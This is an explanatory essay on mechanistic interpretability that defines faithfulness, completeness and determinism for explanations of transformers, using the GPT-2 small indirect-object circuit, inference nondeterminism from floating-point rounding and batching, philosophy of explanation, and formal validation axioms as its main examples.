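# Criteria for deterministic, complete and faithful mechanistic explanations of transformers

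## Transformers, circuits and what a mechanistic explanation says

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A mechanistic explanation describes which internal steps produce a given behaviour, meaning a pattern of inputs and outputs together with the number that measures it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Researchers ask whether an explanation matches the model (faithfulness), whether it leaves anything out (completeness), and whether any part of it or of the method behind it depends on chance (determinism). All three words have several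 meanings in the literature, and defining any of them precisely requires some knowledge of how a transformer works internally.

### One forward pass

A transformer language model takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are the entries in the model's vocabulary, mostly words and pieces of words. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

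A forward pass is one run of the model from text to prediction. It begins with a lookup: each token gets a vector, its embedding, to which GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, and every layer then adds something to it. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP adds. No component overwrites the stream. To get rid of earlier content, a component has to add its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

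Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. For each token $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$ over that token and the tokens before it, and the weights add up to one. The head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. It then reads the stream $x_j$ at each of those tokens, multiplies it by learned matrices, and adds the weighted total to the stream at $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

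The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where it attends, by comparing a "query" vector from token $i$ with a "key" vector from token $j$. An analyst can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it copies. Elhage and colleagues also show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, although the usual way of writing the equations hides this.

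An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. The numbers in the middle are the activations of its neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them to probabilities. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each component reads it, complicates the algebra but not the outline.)

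### The pass as a graph

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the embedding plus the outputs of all the components before it. It is therefore natural to draw the forward pass as a directed graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output, even many layers later. The analyst chooses the level of detail. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a coarse graph can have only heads and MLPs as nodes, while a finer one can separate queries, keys and values, individual neurons, or token positions. The GPT-2 small graph they searched has about 32,000 edges.

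A circuit is a subgraph that an analyst claims produces a behaviour. It can be a tiny part of the model. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17, and the automatic search by Conmy and colleagues kept 68 edges for this behaviour.

A circuit's nodes take input from nodes outside it, so anyone who wants to run the circuit alone has to decide what to use in place of those inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit's output on a given input as the full model's output when every node outside the circuit is knocked out. This definition does not specify how to knock out a node.

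### Ablation and interchange intervention

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what the component contributes. Suppose a model should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the logit for "Rome" falls sharply when an analyst sets the output of one MLP layer to zero. This shows that the layer matters, but not what it contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the activations carry several facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement is about a location. Losing any of these could spoil the answer.

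Zero is also an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. They computed these averages over sentences with the same grammar as the test sentences but with three unrelated names, so the replacement value kept the form of the sentence but lost the information about which name appeared twice.

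An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more selective. The analyst runs the model on one input but replaces the value of an internal component with the value it takes on another input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the analyst runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of an MLP layer, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the layer's own. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are in English and concern location, so neither feature can explain the change. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model represents the language.

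The experiment is precise, but it detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any machinery that works identically for the Louvre and the Colosseum. Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives which interactions it misses for idealised pairs of sites in a network.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

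The best-known circuit in a language model performs a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues chose this task because it is real language but has a simple solution: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

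They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small gave "Mary" (or its equivalent) a higher logit than "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. This gap, the logit difference, is their measure of the behaviour. The choice of measure matters more than one might expect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scores the model's next token as right or wrong, puts the accuracy of the same model on the same task at 79.7%. The figures don't conflict, since "Mary" can outrank "John" and still lose to some third word. (In the data of Wang and colleagues the correct name had an average probability of only 49%.)

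The published circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* produce the same signal in two steps. *Previous token heads* first copy information about "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads, working at the second "John", then attend to that word. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) read the signal from the second "John" and feed it into the queries of the *name mover heads*, which copy whatever name they attend to into the prediction. The signal makes them attend less to "John" and therefore mostly to "Mary". Two *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The remaining group, the *backup name mover heads*, takes over when an experimenter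 disables the regular ones, which complicates any claim that a circuit is complete.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits. At each step they used path patching, a form of interchange intervention in which the replacement value reaches only the later components under study. They then used other methods to check what the heads do. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The whole circuit reproduces most of the logit difference.

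The published explanation covers only attention heads and assigns no role to the MLPs. Disabling individual MLPs after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task.

### Learned features

Heads and neurons are convenient nodes because they are already part of the architecture, but they may be the wrong ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by spreading each feature over many neurons and using only a few features at a time.

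Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes the activations at one point in the model and reconstructs them as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned set. These directions then serve as nodes in place of neurons. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP inside a circuit. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in a transcoder for GPT-2 small whose strongest input tokens include "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". The feature seems to respond to Polish surnames.

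Both devices are approximations, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions into GPT-4, and the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Strictly speaking, an explanation in terms of such features describes the substitute rather than the original model. The need for a substitute is also less clear than it was a few years ago, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

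### The "what" and the "where"

Whatever its units, a mechanistic explanation has two halves. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call them the *what*, meaning the algorithm that the network carries out, and the *where*, meaning the place in the network that carries it out. What joins them is a mapping, a rule that translates activations inside the model into the variables of the explanation. In their formal version, if the algorithm has a variable with possible values $f_0, \dots, f_m$, the mapping for that variable is a function

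$$\tau_j : \mathbb{R}^{|V_j|} \to \{f_0, \dots, f_m\}$$

which takes the activations of a group of neurons $V_j$ and returns one of those values.

For the IOI task, the *what* is the three-step recipe, and the *where* is the set of 26 heads and the token positions at which they act. Either one alone is a weak explanation, because the recipe would solve the task even if GPT-2 small didn't use it, and a list of heads doesn't explain how the model produces the answer.

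The link between the halves can also change the *what*. "Discard the name that occurs twice" could mean that the S-inhibition heads pass on the name itself, or that they pass on its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the outputs of these heads from altered sentences, and found that the logit difference came to roughly

$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

Here $S_{pos}$ is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is inverted. $S_{tok}$ is defined the same way for the name signal, except that it is 0 when the name is unrelated. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. To a large extent, the model rules out a position in the sentence rather than a particular name, which a reader could not have inferred from the recipe.

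Researchers differ over whether to look first for the circuit or the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues distinguish a "where-then-what" strategy, which finds a circuit and then interprets it, from a "what-then-where" strategy, which starts from candidate algorithms and searches the network for a place where one of them fits. The work on IOI mostly follows the first strategy.

### The exact replay

A mechanistic explanation has to add something to a full description of the network, because researchers already have that description. Anyone with the weights of GPT-2 small can replay every step of the computation that leads to "Mary", and can stop or alter it at any point. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) grants that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model, but argues that weights and vectors don't give people an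 understanding of the principles at work.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think that understanding a network requires a compact explanation. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that many trained networks are like Go, because most of what a network stores is detail about a complicated world, and such detail may not compress. If they are right, some behaviours have no short explanation. IOI seems more likely to have one, which is partly why researchers picked it.

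Even very small transformers raise the problem. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, and multiplied out the weights until every term related tokens directly to other tokens. In their view this left no "algorithmic mystery", but the result was a set of tables, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens a single table has some 2.5 billion entries. They compare this to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. Like him, the analyst has the rules but does not understand what they mean.

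The replay of GPT-2 small matches the model at every step and omits nothing, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of why the model wrote "Mary". People want an answer like the three-step recipe, even though it leaves out almost everything the model does to produce that word.

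## What "deterministic" means for a model, a method and an explanation

A model is deterministic if the same weights and the same text always give the same numbers. A replay of GPT-2 small is exact only if this holds, and researchers often assume it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls neural networks deterministic functions and describes experiments on them as "perfectly reproducible". A method is deterministic if it returns the same explanation every time someone runs it on the same model with the same settings. An explanation is deterministic if it fixes the model's output instead of only making that output likely. Any one of the three can be deterministic when the other two are not.

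### Sampling a token

The forward pass ends in probabilities, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, turns them into a token. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. In the IOI data the right name has an average probability of 49%, so this procedure would produce it about half the time. A setting called temperature, $T$, makes the draw more or less adventurous:

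$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the token with the highest logit, and at temperature 0 the sampler always picks that token, a method called greedy decoding.

Even the random draws are usually repeatable, because a formula generates them from a stored number, the seed. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats sampling as a deterministic function of the logits and the sampler's state. It calls a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always get logits that are identical to the last bit, and identical tokens, at every position that both reach. The definition assumes that the weights, the number formats and the relevant details of hardware and software stay fixed. It doesn't require the logits to be correct, so a system with a bug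 that always produced the same wrong logits would still be deterministic.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet ordinary servers still give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

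The differences start with rounding. Single precision, also called FP32, stores a number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

The order of addition therefore matters, and a transformer adds up long lists of numbers at every layer.

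Researchers disagreed about why the order of addition changes between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab rejected this explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives identical bits every time. In its account, the order changes because the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies. With a small batch, the software may split each sum among processor cores that would otherwise be idle, which changes the order of addition. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. Later measurements fit this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found exactly the same error statistics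 for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which would be expected from a few fixed orders of addition but not from random noise.

Such errors change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities at temperature 1 depends only on the gap between their logits:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b}$$

Yuan and colleagues show the candidate next tokens at a point where two runs diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a logit gap of 0.125. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, almost no gap. Both runs used bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size one rounding step is enough to close the gap.

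Flips of this kind are rare. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small Qwen model's predictions for the same sequences run singly and in a batch of 32. In the 16-bit format FP16, the top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions, and in all 62 the gap was under 0.05. A further comparison of number formats gave 320 flips in bfloat16, 45 in FP16 and none in single precision.

A single changed token can alter the rest of a long answer, though, because the model then continues from different text. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with greedy decoding on competition mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these set-ups was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in single precision.

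### Fixes, and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten programs took 42 seconds instead of 26. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang soon added similar deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's.

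These modes do not remove every source of variation, because servers also split long prompts into chunks and reuse earlier computations, and either can change the arithmetic. On Gemma3-4B, Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave matching logits in none of 90 comparisons between chunk sizes. Their own engine, for which they give a largely machine-checked proof of determinism, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports faster batch-invariant serving, which takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

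An interpretability researcher who works on one machine with a fixed batch size may never notice the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips when they ran the same sequences alone twice. But a clean result can depend on the set-up. In one bfloat16 test, batching changed nothing for sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it disturbed about 54% of predictions for batches of 8 and 16. Experiments within one fixed configuration can therefore fairly be called "perfectly reproducible", but a laboratory with different GPUs may get different numbers.

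### Which computation to explain

If the numbers a model computes depend on the machine, an explanation must specify which computation it explains. One candidate is the ideal network, which computes with real numbers and no rounding. Algebra on the weights, such as multiplying matrices in advance, is strictly valid only for this network. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a guarantee about the ideal network need not hold for the network that actually runs. Rounding can also change what a transformer can compute. In exact arithmetic, a transformer without position information, and without a rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones, cannot distinguish different orders of the same tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) shows that a transformer with rounding can recover most of the order,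 because sums taken in different orders round differently. The proof uses a network constructed by hand, so it is not evidence that trained models do this.

At the other extreme, an explanation could account for every bit of one implementation's computation. It would have to include the order of additions on a particular GPU, and a software update could make it false. Some questions do require this detail. For example, explaining why 8 of the Feynman answers contained "New York City" requires knowing how requests were batched. A circuit could explain at most why the two continuations were so close.

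For most purposes, a better target is to match the model's logits within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$. The explanation may then put the top token's logit too low by up to $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up's too high by up to $\varepsilon$, so it is guaranteed to agree with the model on the top token only when the model's gap between them exceeds $2\varepsilon$. When the gap is smaller, the explanation should report a near-tie. Measured noise suggests a lower limit for $\varepsilon$. In bfloat16, batching changed the gap in the small Qwen model by at most 0.375 in 99.9% of cases, so an explanation that matched the model much more closely than this would be fitting rounding error. For comparison, the average gap between the two names in the IOI task is 3.56.

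There is some direct evidence that interpretability tools tolerate such noise. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the batch size and number format while testing probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as sentiment from a model's activations. The probes' classifications changed in 0.076% of cases when both runs processed the same prompt, and in 12.9% when the runs had generated different text. An analyst can therefore avoid most of these changes by giving every run the same tokens. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of answers from different GPUs, arguing that the runs need not match bit for bit as long as the error is too small to change the answer.

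### Repeatable methods

An analyst can make any method that uses random numbers repeatable simply by fixing the seed. Khatri retrained all the probes with the same seed and reproduced every accuracy figure exactly, but points out that this does not show how much a probe would change under a different seed.

Some differences between seeds come from the data rather than from randomness in the algorithm. In the circuit-discovery experiments of *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the seed determines which prompts the method receives, so changing the seed changes the data set. *Explanation Multiplicity* also finds that circuits change with analytic settings such as the ablation type and the metric, and fixing the seed does not remove this variation.

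### Fixing an output or making it likely

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Hempel distinguished explanations that logically imply what they explain from those that only make it probable. Newton's laws, together with the masses, positions and velocities of the Sun and Mars, imply where Mars will be next year. A doctor who explains that John Jones recovered from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin relies on a statistical law. Most patients who take penicillin recover, so Jones's recovery was very likely but not logically implied. Hempel called this kind of explanation inductive-statistical.

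A deduction can also have a probability as its conclusion. If a fair coin lands heads half the time and tosses are independent, then the chance of heads after a long run of heads must still be one half. Hempel called this kind of explanation deductive-statistical. It explains the probability but not how any particular toss lands.

A language model's probabilities can have an explanation of this deductive kind, since the forward pass computes them. They depend only on the differences between logits, so the explanation has to give the difference between each token's logit and that of a reference token. For GPT-2 small, that is about 50,000 numbers. The IOI circuit concerns only one of them, the difference between "Mary" and "John", so explaining it does not explain the whole distribution. At the average difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", but the probability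 of "Mary" could still be 90% or 9%.

In Hempel's account, a statistical explanation must give its outcome a high probability, so a probability of 49% does not explain why the sampler drew a particular token. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes Wesley Salmon's rival account, in which an unlikely outcome can be explained as well as a likely one if the explanation cites every factor that affects the probability. The encyclopedia also raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains only the probabilities of radioactive decay and not the individual decays. This question does not need settling for a seeded sampler, because its random number is calculated, and that number and the probabilities together imply the token.

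The published explanation of IOI is statistical for a different reason. Its three-step recipe ranks "Mary" above "John" on every sentence, whereas GPT-2 small does so on 99.3% of them. The recipe is therefore false as a universal law, but it can serve as a statistical law that makes the right ranking very likely. The model itself always produces the same ranking for a given sentence. The exceptions come from details that the recipe omits, so an analyst would have to add those details or restrict the input domain to deduce the ranking strictly.

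### What does not follow from determinism

An explanation can be false even when the model, the method and the explanation itself are all deterministic. Suppose a program examines GPT-2 small and always reports that the model outputs whichever name comes first in the sentence. The method is repeatable, the model is deterministic on a fixed machine, and the explanation gives one answer for every prompt. That answer is right when the IOI sentence starts "When Mary and John". But if the sentence starts "When John and Mary", the explanation predicts "John", while the model still normally favours "Mary".

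A valid deduction from true premises can also fail as an explanation. In Salmon's example, men who regularly take birth control pills do not get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and therefore he does not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

Randomness in a method is not evidence against its findings. A search could start from randomly chosen heads, take a different route each time and sometimes find nothing. If one run finds that the S-inhibition heads carry a position signal, other researchers can still test that claim with interchange interventions. Similarly, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if a random search found them.

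Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand than biological ones because they are "closed, deterministic systems" that people built. Repeatable experiments and full access to the weights do help, but they don't guarantee that a network has a short explanation. Imagine a network that has memorised a yes or no for every whole number up to a million, each chosen by a coin toss. The list takes a million bits to write down. In any fixed language, fewer than one in a million such lists has a description at least 21 bits shorter, because there are so few shorter descriptions. So although the network always gives the same answer for the same number, for almost every such list the shortest complete account of its answers is about as long as the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who link understanding to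 compression, would call such data incomprehensible.

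## How a claim to explain a behaviour is specified

A claim specification states which inputs an explanation covers, which number it should reproduce, and how large an error would refute it. Without these details, nobody can test the explanation, because it is unclear what would count as a disagreement with the model. For example, the claim "GPT-2 small discards the repeated name" includes none of them.

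### The items of a specification

A claim has to name the measure of the behaviour, because an explanation of why GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one need not explain the probability the model gives that name. The claim also has to specify the input domain, meaning the set of prompts it covers. A procedure that generates the prompts is better than a description such as "sentences with two names", because others can use it to generate new examples.

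The analyst also has to choose a level of description (heads, neurons, learned features or individual weights) and specify how activations at that level map to the terms of the explanation. Without this mapping, nobody can tell which activations to examine to check a claim such as "the model has found the repeated name".

A claim also specifies which interventions are permitted. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks researchers to name the class of interventions their claim depends on, and to say which changes inside the model their measurements cannot tell apart. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats interventions, like inputs, as drawn from a distribution. A claim is then about the expected value of a score over both distributions, and the analyst can put a confidence interval around that value. When Asiaee applied this to IOI circuits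 and to networks that read handwritten digits, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

The remaining items are the tolerance and whether the claim holds for every input or only on average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the effect of a set of components $S$ on one input $x$ as

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

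where $f$ is the model, $M$ is the measure, and the bracket means that the analyst has replaced the activations of $S$ with reference values. Averaging this over the prompts gives one figure for the whole behaviour, but the average can mislead. If disabling a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the sentences and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero, even though the head matters on every sentence.

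Researchers often omit part of this specification. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined 10 deliberately selected interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Many cited a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without stating when such a score would support one. A larger audit with two human coders found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

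### The IOI claim, loosely and in full

A typical summary of the IOI result would be: "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one." With every item filled in from the work of Wang and colleagues, the claim looks like this:

| Item | Full claim |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and measure | The logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, at the end of the sentence |
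| Input domain | Sentences from 15 templates, with random one-token names, places and objects |
| Level of description | 26 attention heads at particular token positions; MLPs, layer normalisation and embeddings stay as they are |
| Mapping | Seven groups of heads, each with a stated function |
| Permitted interventions | Replace each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences from the same template that have three unrelated names |
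| Tolerance | 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56 |
| Every input or average | Average over the domain |

The tolerance is a reconstruction, because Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 without setting a limit beforehand. The gap is a difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The circuit could therefore rank the names wrongly on some sentences and still meet the claim.

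The input domain also matters. Wang and colleagues tried passages with an extra sentence about the indirect object in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the model preferred the subject only 0.4% of the time. The full version of the claim doesn't cover these passages, but someone who had read only the loose version could argue either way about whether the first result refutes it.

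Even the full version's mapping is incomplete. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sketched a stricter test of the IOI circuit but did not carry it out, because the published account doesn't specify how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job, or exactly what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The position signal, for example, could be absolute (the fourth token) or relative (a certain number of tokens back).

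### Which explanations are mechanistic, and which are better

A claim can be fully specified without describing a mechanism. For example, the claim could be only that the logit difference tends to fall as sentences get longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require a mechanistic explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the neural network, up to the probabilities it computes, but not the software around it. This rules out explaining a system's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this restriction reflects how the field happened to develop.

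An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist in the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" gives a cause but is not ontic, because there is no aether. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) tries to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only later learns a method that generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this explanation as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised efficiency measure. The condition is hard to apply because, as they admit, there may be no clear test of whether a feature in a network is real. They rely instead on a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it posits did not exist.

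A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives every causal step from input to output. An example is "Heating made the atoms vibrate more, which increased their spacing and so the length of the rod." "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" does not qualify, because it cites a law instead of giving the steps.

An explanation is *falsifiable* if it yields predictions that an experiment could contradict. "The model chose Mary because its circuits suit the task" is not falsifiable, because it is consistent with any result.

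Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, then list virtues for choosing between two explanations that both qualify, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. *Accuracy* is the probability $P(x_T \mid E)$ that an explanation $E$ gives to the data it was made for. They split its logarithm into *descriptiveness*, which scores each observation separately, and *co-explanation*, the extra credit for accounting for observations together. *Precision* is the expected value of the same logarithm over possible data, which rewards explanations that make risky predictions. They split it the same way into *power* and *unification*. The *prior* is the explanation's probability given background theory.

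The other virtues are less tied to the observed data. A *consistent* explanation doesn't contradict itself. A *simple* one can have few entities, a short description or a short program. A *fruitful* one succeeds on data that nobody had when making it. An explanation is *hard to vary* if every small edit lowers $\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity. A *nomological* explanation uses general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability and causal-mechanistic form as essential, and simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important grounds for choosing between explanations. They find circuit explanations weak on unification and co-explanation, because researchers mostly study each circuit on its own.

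These formulas show why a claim needs a tolerance. GPT-2 small occasionally departs from the IOI recipe, so the recipe, taken literally, gives the observed data a probability of zero and scores no better than a recipe that is always wrong. The analyst can compare the two only by adding an expected error rate.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Palumbo and colleagues provide tests with an explicit tolerance. They cut the network $t$ into consecutive stages $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and require the explanation to be a program with the same number of stages, $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Here $t_{\le i}$ means the first $i$ stages run in order, and $t_{>i}$ means the rest. The mapping $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after stage $i$ into the explanation's symbols ($\alpha_0$ translates the input), and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Four conditions, or axioms, must hold at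 every stage for inputs $x$ from a stated distribution.

*Prefix equivalence*: run the network and the explanation separately from the start to stage $i$, and their states match.

$$\Pr[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

*Component equivalence*: give stage $i$ of the explanation the network's own state from just before that stage, and the results match.

$$\Pr[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

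*Prefix replaceability*: let the explanation do everything up to stage $i$ and the network do the rest, and the final answer stays the same.

$$\Pr[t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

*Component replaceability*: let the explanation do stage $i$ alone, and the final answer stays the same.

$$\Pr[t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

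Palumbo and colleagues informally state two further axioms about compiling the explanation back into a network, but leave them for future work. The strong axiom requires a compiler that would reproduce the original network, including its weights, while the weak one requires only that the compiled network have the same architecture and number of parameters.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ here is a share of inputs rather than a gap between logits. The analyst estimates it by counting failures on a test set and taking the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. The estimate is therefore above zero even when there are no failures. With 80,000 test inputs, it would be $1 - 0.05^{1/80{,}000} \approx 0.0000374$. Every condition requires equality, so the network's output must be discrete, such as its top token. For IOI, an analyst would have to test something like which name ranks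 higher instead of the logit difference.

The component tests give each stage of the explanation a correct starting point, so they can't detect errors that build up from one stage to the next. If each stage fails on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of inputs, the first $i$ stages could fail on a share as large as $i\varepsilon_0$. With an error of 1% per stage, the bound is 24% after 24 stages and 100% after 100, where it no longer guarantees anything. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound only by assuming that $\gamma_i$ exactly undoes $\alpha_i$ and that every stage of the network is reversible.

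### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part conditions, called clauses. For example, $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$ means "$x_0$ or $x_1$, and also $x_1$ or not $x_2$". Making $x_0$ true and the other two false satisfies it. Palumbo and colleagues generated two million formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable, and trained a two-layer transformer on 60% of them. The model reads a formula token by token and predicts "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. It reached 99.76% accuracy on the test formulas.

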